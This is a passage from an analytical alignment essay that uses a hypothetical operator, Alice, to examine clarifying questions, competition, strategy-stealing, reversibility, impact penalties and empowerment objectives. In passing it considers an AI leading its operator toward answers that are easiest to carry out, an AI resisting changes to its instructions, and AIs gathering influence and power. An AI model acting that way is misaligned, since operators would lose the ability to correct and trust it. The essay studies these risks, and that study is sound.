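A clarifying question can do this by setting Alice's agenda. She might have planned to start with how she wants to live with her neighbours, and to consider the moral standing of digital minds much later, after reading and talking about consciousness. Because of the contract, she has to consider digital minds first. The order matters if her view on one subject affects how she approaches the next. Rivals also have some control over the order, because they decide what to offer and when. Her AI could protect her by saving its questions and asking them in the order she had chosen, but it would then miss the deadlines.

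Those deadlines are a second way for competition to affect Alice's deliberation. With an hour to answer, she will probably rely on her first reaction or on whatever her AI recommends. Apart from competition, there is very little reason to hurry. In a discussion of how soon people should settle space, Christiano guessed that society would lose about a billionth of the value at stake for each year of delay. Alice has to hurry because a competitor will act if she doesn't. Her AI may be able to get her more time, perhaps by offering a fee to keep the contract open for a year, but the fee would reduce the influence it is saving for her.

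Asking the question also gives Alice information. To explain it, her AI has to tell her about the guarantee, and she learns that she is in danger. She may also learn who is winning, which Christiano had a particular reason to want hidden. Suppose Alice and Bob begin negotiating before either knows who will end up more powerful. Both have reason to agree to treat the loser well. If they negotiate slowly while the competition runs at full speed, the result becomes clear before they agree, and the winner no longer has that reason. Christiano suggested that they might quickly make a minimal agreement to stay ignorant of the result until they had reached a better one. If Alice's AI then asked her about whether she needs protection, she could learn much of what she had agreed not to know.

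Her AI could leave out the context and ask only whether digital minds matter. This would shield her from the news, but the AI might still not know what she would want done about the contract. She could think that digital minds matter somewhat and either accept or refuse a small risk of mistreating them in return for her own safety. The AI has to describe the danger to find out which she would choose.

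Even an AI with no wish to mislead Alice has to choose what to include in its briefing, and over one hour that choice could decide the matter. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that some people could end up in closed bubbles, where the AI systems they deal with directly heavily filter all their information. It also warns that people may keep trusting an early, imperfect system after better ones appear. Alice is unusually exposed to both dangers because withdrawing from the competition means relying on her AI for news of it.

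She could consult several advisers, including some with interests of their own. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think this can work. It models a person who gets advice from several AI systems whose goals all differ from hers and whose providers act strategically. Under certain conditions, she does as well as she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. The central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to her own. If one adviser cares too much about safety and another too little, a mixture may match her even though neither does. On this model, competition among advisers can improve the information Alice gets, so keeping all competition away from her might be a mistake. But the model assumes the person has a utility function from the start. If Alice has not yet decided how much digital minds matter, the mixture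 has nothing definite to match, and she could end up with whichever adviser argues best.

Finally, competition can affect Alice through what it commits her to. Suppose she signs, spends ten years thinking, and concludes that digital minds matter and that the ones on her machines are miserable, but the contract still binds her. If she would have reached the same conclusion without the contract, as she may have, the formula is satisfied, but she has lost much of her power to act on that conclusion. The commitment could also affect what she concludes, because it gives her a motive to believe that the minds she rented out cannot suffer.

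The other influences do less harm if Alice can revise her answer. If she gives a hurried answer about a one-month contract, she can reconsider it later at her own pace, and the competition has done little more than interrupt her afternoon. If the contract is permanent, she can't undo the consequences of her hurried answer.

### How many questions an operator can answer

A single interruption would do little harm to a long deliberation, so whether operators would be overwhelmed, as the commenter predicted, depends on how often their AIs interrupt them. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's AI meets 40 new cases a day and can handle 95% of them alone. It asks her about the other two, and each takes her two hours. Four hours a day is tiring but leaves time for other thought. Now suppose that the number of cases doubles every six months.

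| Time since she withdrew | New cases a day | Alice's hours a day if 5% still need her | Share that can need her if she is to stay at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 4 | 5% |
| 6 months | 80 | 8 | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 160 | 16 | 1.25% |
| 2 years | 640 | 64 | about 0.3% |

After a year, Alice spends all her waking hours on her AI's questions. After two years there are not enough hours in the day.

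The table's third column assumes that Alice's AI learns nothing from her answers, which is too pessimistic. Once she has settled one contract involving digital minds, her AI can apply the answer to similar offers. If all the additional offers resemble ones she has already considered, the number of questions need not rise. A greater variety of cases is harder to manage than a greater number of similar ones.

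Staying at four hours requires the share of cases that need her to halve every six months. At two answers a day, she gives about 365 answers in that time, so every 365 answers must halve the share. This is hard because early answers usually settle the most common cases, and later ones cover fewer.

Suppose instead that the share is inversely proportional to the total number of answers she has given, so that doubling the total halves the share. Let A be the total so far and n the number of new cases a day. The number of questions a day is then proportional to n/A, and this is also the rate at which A grows. Since n grows exponentially, A eventually grows at half the exponential rate of n, and so does Alice's workload, which then doubles every twelve months instead of every six. Her earlier answers slow the growth of her workload, which delays the overload but does not prevent it.

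The load therefore stays bounded only if earlier answers settle later cases at least as fast as new kinds of case arrive. A competitor who benefits from acting in ways no existing rule anticipates will try to prevent this. But exponential growth in questions of value is a large assumption. If most of the novelty is in weapons, software and tactics, the share of new cases that needs Alice's input could fall quickly without any effort from her. The two-hour figure may still be too low for the questions that remain, such as the moral standing of other minds, which philosophers have long debated.

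### When the operator becomes the target

Clarifying questions also make Alice easier to manipulate, which was the commenter's other worry. Without them, a rival who wants to influence her AI through her has to guess which of her opinions matter. He can tell from a pending question about the contract that she is undecided and that a fifth of her computing capacity depends on the answer. He may have made the offer to prompt the question.

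Her AI could try to protect her, but Dai and Christiano disagreed about how well that would work. Dai imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation about ethics, and Christiano's AI would have to tell this apart from an honest attempt to discuss what is right. Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker might generate many messages and send the one most likely to mislead, but an equally capable defender could also predict that message's effect.

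He supported this with a simple case. Let J be the judgement an operator would reach after ideal deliberation. Her AI cannot observe J. It sees the judgement she actually reaches, which the attacker may have distorted by sending her a message M, and it uses this to form its best estimate of J. Call that estimate Ĵ. Suppose the AI knows everything the attacker knows, written K, and also knows that he sent M. Then the attacker's own expectation of the final estimate is

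E[Ĵ | K, M] = E[J | K],

and this is the same whichever message he picks. If a message reliably makes people keener on contracts, the AI knows this too and gives less weight to the operator's enthusiasm. The attacker may still get lucky, but he cannot expect to push the estimate in a direction of his choosing.

Christiano listed several complications: nobody has defined ideal deliberation, an AI that defers to its operator does more than treat her judgement as evidence, and attackers may know things about other people that the defending AI doesn't. For Alice, the lack of a definition is the most serious, because the argument assumes there is a J to estimate. If she could reasonably end up on either side depending on whom she talks to first, a rival who reaches her first may not have distorted anything. Even if the argument holds, it protects only the AI's estimate. Alice has still read the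 message, and she continues deliberating with whatever beliefs it gave her.

Dai considered a filter that learns what each person would naturally say and flags anything unusual as a sign that someone has compromised them. He thought this could itself do harm. If Alice honestly changed her mind in a way the filters didn't predict, her AI would have to warn her that speaking openly might get her blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people thought. If the early filters were bad, people might be unable to cooperate on better ones because they couldn't tell a sincere collaborator from an attacker. Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects instead of modelling the speaker, though he accepted that the two approaches would look much alike in Dai's example.

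His main answer was that people could put off difficult moral discussion until the dangerous period was over and rely on carefully chosen sources until then. He worried that they might instead keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to shield them. Clarifying questions add to this worry, because even if Alice is willing to wait, her own AI could raise the subject.

### Whether clarification ever ends

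Joe Rogero's October 2025 essay "Intent alignment seems incoherent" raised a difficulty for AIs that follow their developers' intentions, one that would remain even if nobody were competing. Developers give instructions in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. When an AI meets an ambiguity, it can use its own judgement or ask, but the answer will also be in ordinary language, with new ambiguities. At some point the AI must stop asking and act, and it has to choose that point well enough to avoid being gravely mistaken about what the developers meant.

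So the AI still has to use its own judgement. According to Rogero, it must decide how far to go and what to sacrifice in ways the developers would endorse, since even "Optimize this processor" could lead to disaster if taken too far. It must also weigh conflicting instructions, such as making code fast and making it easy to maintain, and recognise when the developers have asked for something they would hate to get. He thought an AI that did all this well in unforeseen cases would carry out something close to coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that did it less well would eventually act against its developers' wishes, and he expected this to happen before AIs became better at alignment research than the best human researchers. He presented all of this as a confusion that he hoped someone would clear up.

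The endless chain of questions is less troubling if each answer leaves less at stake than the one before. Suppose Alice says she will sign only if the digital minds are well treated. Her AI asks what counts as good treatment, and she says a life that a reasonable person would be glad to have. That is still vague, but it rules out most of the terrible possibilities. If each answer settles half of what was at stake, about 3% remains after five answers, and the AI can reasonably guess the rest. Most instructions work this way, which is why people can employ one another.

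However, some answers raise questions as big as the ones they settle. If Alice decides that digital minds are people, her AI needs to know whether copying one creates a second person, whether deleting the copy is killing, and whether a thousand copies should get a thousand votes. This is likely when Alice has not yet formed a view and her AI is asking her to form one. If she already has a settled wish but has never mentioned it, her AI will soon have nothing left to ask.

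Rogero also set corrigibility aside, at least as an explicit topic, so he did not examine an AI that does not try to guess its operator's deeper values and avoids irreversible steps she has not approved. Such an AI would sometimes miss good opportunities, a smaller failure than the kind he had in mind.

Seth Herd, whose work the essay had cited, replied that he largely agreed about the long term, since people have few long-term intentions for an AI to follow. But Herd used "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following a particular person's instructions as that person meant them at the time. He thought this was still coherent, though it had problems. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he describes a version called "do what I mean and check", in which an AI predicts the likely results of a major request and checks them with the person before going ahead.

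Rogero answered that short-term instructions run into the same difficulty. Suppose a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which developers send instructions. If the AI obeys him, it follows messages regardless of whose intentions they express. If it ignores him, it must have some other way to judge what the developers want. Rogero thought that an AI able to do this reliably would be hard to distinguish from one that shares the developers' long-term aims.

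This rejoinder identifies a real weakness, and Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* had already acknowledged it. Herd asks how an AI would confirm who its legitimate operators are, what it should do if they die or disagree, and how it would resist increasingly convincing impostors, but he offers no good solutions. Still, recognising an impostor seems to require much less than knowing someone's values. A bank clerk can refuse a forged cheque without knowing the customer's values. An AI could combine passwords, a record of normal behaviour and a rule to stop when something looks wrong. These safeguards can fail, but they do not require the AI to work out everything its developers would want on reflection.

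Herd's reply therefore seems right about instruction-following, but it helps Christiano's plan less than one might hope. An AI can follow short-term intentions only if someone forms them. Alice withdrew so that she would not have to keep giving instructions, and she has no intention about the contract for her AI to follow. The objection was that checking with her, as Herd recommends, would bring her back into the competition. She could leave a standing instruction for such cases, but she would have to give it before knowing what they were.

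Herd also worried about the reverse, an AI influencing its operator. An AI that cares most about completing its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. He suggested making the AI care most about following future instructions, perhaps with a warning not to coerce its operator into giving them. Alice's AI needs a similar warning about its questions, because it could save itself a lot of work by using them to lead her towards the answer that is easiest to carry out.

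### Whether deliberation needs competition

The argument so far has assumed that deliberation goes better when competition cannot affect it. Dai was not sure, and wrote to Christiano that perhaps people had deliberated as well as they had only because competition forced them to. On his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered and to keep up with others' living standards. Without that pressure, these standards might change as aimlessly as fashions do, because people use their beliefs partly to show others what sort of people they are. New technology could also disrupt the standards without anyone intending it, as Dai thought cable news and social media had recently done.

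Christiano had expressed a related fear in his essay. If people's resources no longer depend on how well they think, someone who never considers what to do with her wealth will keep all of it. So will a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions, and a careless person who would eventually build a misaligned AI. Competition would normally reduce their influence. Christiano was still comfortable with decoupling on balance. He saw little evidence that societies with secure property and a good life for everyone would permanently decline, and he pointed out that violence and insecure property are essential to many scenarios where societies do decline.

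Dai replied that he could hardly produce direct evidence about the far future, but could already see serious decline in political argument on both left and right. Neither man had a good historical test, because it is hard to find a large society that was rich, safe and free from rivals for long enough to show what happens to its thinking.

In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, the political scientist Ian Shapiro (2017) argues that competition between proposed programmes keeps democracy healthy and that deliberation undermines it. He adds that people with strong preferences and plenty of resources can easily take over institutions meant for deliberation and bargain there for what they want. Elections are a mild form of competition, so his argument does not show that wars or hostile takeovers would improve anyone's thinking. His point about resources gives Christiano a reason to want decoupling,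 but it also suggests that decoupling would be hard to achieve, because Alice and Bob may leave the competition to their AIs and still know that the other has an army.

If competition does discipline people's thinking, some of the pressure that reaches Alice through her AI's questions could be good for her. A person who never wanted to think about her resources would have to when her AI asked about them. A community with false beliefs about the world might notice the errors if its AIs kept reporting failures that those beliefs could not explain. But an hour's deadline does nothing to correct a false belief, and a rival's briefing on the contract favours the answer that suits the rival. Alice would benefit from learning the facts, and her AI could give her those without the deadline.

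Christiano expected people to lose 10% of the future's potential value through avoidable failures of deliberation, and thought competitive discipline might save about half of that, or around 5% of the total. He expected another 10% to be lost to harder failures, and did not think competition would help with most of those. Dai guessed that well over half would be lost, which implies that much more depends on getting deliberation right, but he gave no figure for how much competition would save. They differed mainly over whether people usually recover from bad ideas. Dai asked what would make them recover, and suspected that Christiano was assuming almost everyone eventually would.

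Christiano also thought that most of the avoidable loss would come from people gaining the ability to lock in a poor view, rather than from ordinary bad reasoning. This was one of his largest concerns about the period after alignment, and he leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Alice's permanent contract is a small commitment of this kind. He guessed that the problem of bad deliberation received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment as AI alignment.

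He was also unsure how much time people would have. He expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, but did not know whether a pause would last long enough for biological humans to deliberate. His best guess was that some people, perhaps many, would reach their conclusions at different times over years or decades while still living on Earth. Before then, the parties would have to reach agreements quickly so that slow deliberators did not fall hopelessly behind. He thought even this guess was not very likely to be right. Such agreements would divide power among people who did not yet know what they wanted to do with it, and whoever negotiated for Alice would have to decide which of her options to give up.

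## Keeping options open until the operator has decided

On the face of it, anyone acting for Alice before she knows what she wants should keep as many of her options open as possible. Money, computing capacity, allies and safety would help with nearly anything she might decide on, so her AI can secure these now and let her decide later how to use them. In a discussion of his plan, Christiano suggested that an AI could "get into a good position to influence the world" and ask its user later. He added that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as one that looked for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals.

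This would make many clarifying questions unnecessary, because the AI could act sensibly without the answers. But an AI that gathers influence for an undecided person has to keep up with rivals who know exactly what they want. It also has to recognise, without knowing her values, which actions keep her options open.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption (2019) holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence.

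The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow the same strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's version likewise only requires that an equally good strategy exist, and the aligned AI can look for it with the same methods its rival used. It doesn't have to watch the rival and copy it, which would often be too late.

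He connected the assumption to an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each of the 100 players should expect an equal share of the influence over the future, which leaves people with 99%.

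Taylor's theorems cover unit-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to one, so one player's gain is another's loss. The theorems also need special conditions, and one of them assumes that the coalition already knows the other players' strategies. Real conflicts don't fit these conditions as neatly. For example, a small group can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority cannot copy that threat. Christiano accepted that there was no clean argument for his assumption.

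People who haven't made up their minds need flexible influence, which they can direct later, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips can turn steel into paperclips as soon as it has some. Christiano thought that flexible influence was easiest to gain through ordinary resources, because an aligned AI can follow the same plan for making money as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds into a different bank account. It is harder when a strategy only benefits one set of values. He imagined a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever manoeuvre helps one cause and leaves nothing that anyone else could use. Undecided people can't copy the manoeuvre, although they may be able to keep open the option of setting up a parliament that doesn't favour particular values.

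Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and concluded that it wasn't really true. He still thought it was a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were true and then study the failures one by one. But one reader found the list a persuasive case that the assumption was mostly false, and another wanted the essay to end by telling people not to waste their time on it. They and Christiano were partly judging different things. The assumption looks optimistic as a forecast of what will happen to humanity, but it remains useful as a standard for what an aligned AI should be able to do for an undecided operator, because it lets us ask what she loses by being undecided.

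Several of the eleven failures are disadvantages of this kind. An AI whose goal is "whatever Alice wants" needs Alice to find out what that is, so it has to keep her alive and sane. A rival can hurt it by threatening her, or redirect it by changing her mind. An AI with a goal written into its code doesn't have these weaknesses. Christiano thought that in the extreme people could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them, but that this was very unlikely to be necessary.

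Bargaining is also harder for Alice. AIs with explicit goals can write down a compromise between those goals and pursue it together. Alice has no explicit goal to include, so she and her allies would need a way to govern what they jointly own until they know what to do with it. Christiano believed that people who want flexible influence already have tolerable ways to do this, and he didn't expect the disadvantage to be large.

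Alice's AI must also decide how much to save. It cannot wait until she has deliberated, because every year it either spends on her present life or saves for later. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of them to influencing the future, and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano suggested considering only people's preferences about the long term, in which case unaligned AIs might gain a one-time advantage. Dai thought this too glib, because if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, they could lose much of the future's value through that one-time advantage.

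### Playing against a stronger opponent

Dai doubted, more basically, whether an AI that respects its operator's wishes can compete at all. Flexible influence includes strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop, and an operator may not realise that some of these are valuable until somebody else has them. Christiano replied that if the operator expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than her own AI's, the AI would clearly do better by her standards by doing what the others are doing.

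Dai answered with an example in which he plays chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is getting better positions, and he wants equally good ones, but he doesn't know how to get them. His only remedy is to turn over every decision to an AI of his own that plays directly to win, and to give up any preferences about how to win. He concluded that there is a fundamental tension between an AI that stays within its user's short-term preferences and one that succeeds against strong opponents in the long run.

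Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong short-term preferences in mind. He meant something more like making money for the user and ensuring that she remains in control of it, or acquiring flexible influence that she can use to get what she wants. He didn't mean an instruction such as "start a car company", which an AI would carry out even if it were a poor plan. An AI instructed to make money or acquire influence for the user can choose all its own actions. It would value resources using all the information available to unaligned AIs about which ones turn out to be useful, and the user would still decide what to use them for.

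Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described far narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when he argued that such AIs were safe and on broad ones when he argued that they could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described a step in training and not the AI that people would eventually use, and he agreed that "preferences" needed clearer definition. (He had in mind preferences-on-reflection, since a user may be unable to tell whether she is still in control.)

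His reply is convincing for chess, where a player can hand over every move because he doesn't care about the pieces for their own sake. Alice can likewise leave the choice of encryption or cooling equipment to her AI. The reply is less convincing when a move matters to her apart from its effect on her influence. Dai raised this possibility, suggesting that the most efficient way to gain resources might be to run large numbers of digital minds that suffer. An AI that matched this strategy would gain plenty of flexible influence for its operator, but she might later be horrified by how it had done so.

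### The goal nobody thought of

A small calculation shows why flexible plans are attractive and how they can go wrong. Suppose Alice's AI has thought of three things she might decide to do with her wealth and is choosing between two plans. Plan A is to put all of it into a research laboratory. Plan B is to build a business that hires out digital minds and to save the income for whatever she chooses. The scores measure each plan's value by the standards she ends up with.

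| | She wants to fund research | She wants to rebuild her home town | She wants to provide for her descendants | She decides that digital minds must not be used this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: the laboratory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B: the digital-minds business | 6 | 6 | 6 | −20 |

At first the AI considers only the three goals it has thought of. Let p be the probability that Alice will want to fund research. Plan A is worth 10p on average, while plan B is worth 6 whatever she decides, so plan B is better unless p is above 0.6. If the three goals are equally likely, plan A is worth only about 3.3. The AI doesn't need to know which goal Alice will choose, or to disturb her by asking.

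The last column shows a goal that the AI overlooked. If all four goals are equally likely, plan A is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and plan B is worth (6 + 6 + 6 − 20)/4 = −0.5, so the order reverses. This happens even if the fourth goal is less likely than the others, as long as its probability is above 2/17, or about 12%, and the other three share the rest equally.

Plan B is flexible only relative to the AI's original list of goals, all of which it serves. Adding more goals of the same kind, such as endowing a museum or buying a forest, would make plan B look even safer without helping the AI notice the fourth column. The scores also rest on an unstated judgement, because somebody has to decide, for an operator who has never compared the two, that misusing digital minds is twice as bad as a well-funded laboratory is good.

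One might tell the AI to set aside some probability for goals it hasn't thought of. This wouldn't help it decide which plan to rate lower, since Alice could equally come to believe that the laboratory's research was dangerous. But the more of the world a plan changes, the more there is that Alice might object to for reasons the AI hasn't foreseen. This is a reason for the AI to do less, or at least to choose actions it can undo.

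### Whether "reversible" means anything without values

Shah once argued that a well-motivated AI would easily work out that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how the AI would decide what counted as high-impact before it knew those values. He thought that whether an action was reversible also depended on them. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action, so calling it reversible must mean that one can undo the consequences that matter.

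If the AI is only slightly unsure about its operator's values, it can list the values she might plausibly hold and avoid anything that would be an irreversible disaster under any of them. If it has very little idea what she values, Dai argued, almost any action could be irreversible and high-impact by some standard. For example, a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters, might conclude that all available resources should go into preventing the technological progress that leads to settling space, for fear that settlement would multiply suffering. By that standard, a year spent on anything else, including doing nothing, is an irreversible loss.

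Shah answered that he had meant something less exact. The AI should avoid actions that would seem crazy to humans, and should get a person's approval before taking any. It doesn't need a perfect understanding of "irreversible" to do this. Most employees have a fair idea of when to use their own initiative and when to ask their manager, without having first settled what is good. He agreed that his idea was closer to continuing the status quo. He imagined people gradually expanding what the AI may do, while being very cautious about anything with large effects, so that they had time to find out what they wanted.

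This seems a good answer for most decisions, because it turns a question about what is valuable into one about how people react, and an AI has a great deal of evidence about that. It would have caught plan B in the table if the AI could foresee that a business renting out minds would alarm many people. It has two limits in Christiano's setting. The first is that people have no reactions yet to some of the choices that new technology brings. Shah conceded something similar, that future events might differ from anything an AI could learn from the past and that he didn't know how to deal with such unknowns. The second is that expanding the AI's powers gradually takes time, which rivals may not allow. Shah accepted that a competitive disadvantage for cautious AIs would make the problem harder.

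An essay called *reversibility choose the action that can be undone* tries to give the word a meaning that depends less on values. It starts by accepting that, strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, because its effects spread indefinitely. It then measures reversibility by the cost of restoring the things directly involved to something near their original state. A glass that someone tips over on a table is cheap to restore, and one that shatters on the floor is expensive. If R is this cost, EV the expected value of an action and λ a number for how much reversibility matters, the rule is to prefer the action with the highest

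EV − λR.

An advantage of the rule is that people can often estimate R by looking at glasses and floors, without imagining the whole future. The essay also gives an example where the rule breaks down. If Jane tells Jesse a false rumour, correcting Jesse is easy, but he may have told five other people by then. How hard an action is to undo depends on which things one counts as involved in it and what state counts as close enough to the original, so some of Dai's objection still applies.

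Stuart Armstrong used a bucket of water to illustrate that whether a change is irreversible depends on what people value. If people need some liquid and don't care which, replacing the water with purple alcohol changes nothing important. If the water is from the last bath of someone's late husband, any change is irreversible. An AI can't tell which case it is in by inspecting the bucket. Armstrong's work with Mindermann also showed how little people's behaviour reveals about what they want.

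### Penalising changes in what is achievable

Alex Turner joined the exchange between Dai and Shah to say that an AI could recognise low-impact actions with almost no assumptions about anyone's true values. He had developed a method called attainable utility preservation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, discussed below, classes this method as an impact measure. Impact measures keep an AI conservative by penalising departures from some baseline.

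The method gives the AI its ordinary task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it isn't trying to achieve. Before acting, the AI estimates how well it could go on to achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. Let Qᵢ(a) be its estimate for goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) its estimate after doing nothing. With n auxiliary goals, the penalty is the average size of the change,

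penalty(a) = (1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|,

and the AI chooses the action with the best score on its task after subtracting λ times the penalty, where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the operator wants. Breaking the only machine in a factory makes a great many goals harder to achieve, so an AI will detect the damage even with randomly chosen goals. Turner said he had experiments, unpublished at the time, in which random or simple auxiliary goals produced the desired behaviour. He granted that an AI using such goals would sometimes miss a loss that shows up only when measured by a complicated set of values. He thought this would be mostly negligible, because such losses come either from continuing the status quo or from something objectively mild.

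The contract with digital minds is a hard case for that claim. Whether the minds are happy or miserable, they use a fifth of Alice's machines for ever, and her AI's ability to make paperclips, prove theorems or paint bridges is almost the same. A penalty based on such goals would therefore be nearly the same in both cases, although Alice might come to regard the minds' happiness or misery as the most important thing about the contract. An auxiliary goal about the welfare of digital minds could capture the difference, but only if somebody thought to add it.

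The method also conflicts with the plan to accumulate influence. Because the formula uses the absolute size of each change, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the AI could achieve each of three auxiliary goals to a level of 6 if it did nothing. An action that reduced all three to zero would have a penalty of 6, and so would an action that doubled them to 12. This is intentional, since the method is meant to stop AIs from seizing power as well as from breaking things. But an AI that is competing for Alice is supposed to increase what it can do on her behalf, and a strong penalty would make it lose to rivals that had none. A weak penalty might still be useful as a warning, prompting the AI to reconsider any single step that would change a great deal.

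### Empowerment

The penalty measures what the AI can achieve, while another line of research measures what the person can achieve. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support people's agency, mentions two such measures. Turner and colleagues (2021) call an agent powerful if it could do well at many different objectives. The other measure, empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't require a list of objectives. It measures how much an observer could learn about what happens later from a person's actions.

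Suppose Alice can give her AI one of four instructions, and each reliably leads to a different outcome. If she is equally likely to give any of them, her choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the future. If a deal then makes two of the instructions lead to the same outcome, the figure drops to 1.5 bits. If all four lead to the same place, it is zero, and her instructions make no difference. In general the quantity is the mutual information between her action a and a later state s⁺, given the present state s:

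I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ].

The brackets contain the probability of the later state given her action, divided by its probability when an observer doesn't know what she did. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the largest value the whole expression can take over all the ways she might choose her actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turned this into a training objective for assistants. Its starting point is close to the problem here: people may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change them, so an assistant that first tries to infer what they want can go badly wrong. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent who prepares a child to make decisions instead of choosing the best life for them. The assistant in its experiments tries to maximise

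E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

the total information that the person's actions carry over time, where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later steps count for less. The paper calls this effective empowerment, because it calculates the information from what the person actually tends to do and not from the most they could do in principle. Since the sum includes future steps, the assistant has a reason to do things now that will give the person more control later.

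Du and colleagues had approximated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied, which becomes difficult in complicated environments. The new method learns from sequences of past behaviour which later states tend to follow which actions, and uses this to estimate the information. The experiments tested it in a grid where obstacles get in a person's way, including harder versions than Du and colleagues had used, and in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. It outperformed earlier methods on the simpler benchmarks and also worked in *Overcooked*. The assistant had no model of what the person wanted in either setting. In the grid, moving an obstacle helps because it lets the person reach more places, wherever they are trying to go.

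The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, maximising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof treats people as noisily rational and assumes that every way of distributing value over the possible states is equally likely, and that with unlimited time the person could reach any state.

Both cause difficulties in Alice's case. Treating all distributions of value alike is a sensible way to represent ignorance, but the result depends on how one describes the states. If the description records how many machines the contract uses but not whether the minds on them suffer, it again leaves out the overlooked goal. The formal condition that any state can be reached applies only from the starting point, so a permanent contract doesn't violate it while Alice has yet to sign. Once she has signed, she can never return to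 the states in which those machines are free. The guarantee is also about an average over possible goals, but Alice will end up with one particular set of values.

Later work has moved from games to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) argue that an assistant should leave important decisions to the person it is helping, and that existing training methods tend to produce agents that finish the task themselves. Their method, Empower, trains a model on existing text without further human ratings. In tests on difficult programming problems, a simulated programmer working with the Empower assistant succeeded on average nearly three times as often (192% more) as one whose assistant had learned by imitating examples. They also compared their assistant with a strong alternative in a study of 18 people. This is encouraging evidence that empowerment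 can guide a useful assistant. But a programmer with a difficult problem usually knows what a solution would look like, so the wish is only hidden from the assistant. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would work for an operator who hasn't yet formed a wish.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses weaknesses in the original measure. Channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality, so it counts options that Alice would never find or use. It also ignores whether her options help her attain any goals, so a choice between four shades of grey paint scores as highly as a choice between four careers. Nor does it specify how to combine the empowerment of several people. The paper proposes an objective for AIs that deal with whole populations, based on a fair aggregate of people's power across individuals and over time.

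Fairness between people matters a good deal in Christiano's story, because Alice can increase her control over the future by reducing Bob's. An AI that followed a fair aggregate wouldn't do this, but it also wouldn't compete very hard for Alice. The objective seems better suited to AIs that Alice and Bob share, such as one that runs a market or polices an agreement between them, than to AIs they use to compete with each other.

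Effective empowerment has a further difficulty with someone in Alice's position because it relies on her current behaviour. She withdrew to change her mind and is now reading and talking instead of giving orders, so what she does now may be a poor guide to the options she will want later.

An AI will also serve Alice badly if it preserves her wealth but lets her own judgement decay. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how people use AI assistants and found meaningful potential for disempowerment. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may inadvertently encourage behaviour that undermines their longer-term empowerment. In one *HumanAgencyBench* test, by contrast, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question without being told the answer, and the assistant scores well if it supplies useful background and leaves the student to work out the rest. Alice will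 need that kind of help with digital minds, whatever her AI does about her computing capacity.

### What it would do about the contract

An AI that wants to keep Alice's options open should sometimes sign a permanent contract, because refusing can close options too. Suppose that any use she might make of her computing capacity is worth 100 if she still has all of it when she decides, and proportionally less if she has lost some. Without the contract's security guarantee, there is a 30% chance that an attacker takes all of it, so refusing leaves her with 70 on average. Signing permanently gives up a fifth of the capacity but, if the guarantee is perfect, protects the rest, which leaves 80. The AI should therefore sign in this case, and whenever the risk of losing everything is above 20%. It can reach that conclusion without knowing which of her projects she will choose.

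Attainable utility preservation would favour refusal, though for a poor reason. The AI compares each action with doing nothing. Refusing means letting the hour run out, which counts as doing nothing, so it has a penalty of zero however dangerous it is. Signing has a penalty because it changes what the AI can achieve, even if the change is an improvement. The cost-of-restoration rule treats the two options more equally, since it would count the cost of recovering from an attack as well as the cost of escaping from the contract, but both could be unlimited.

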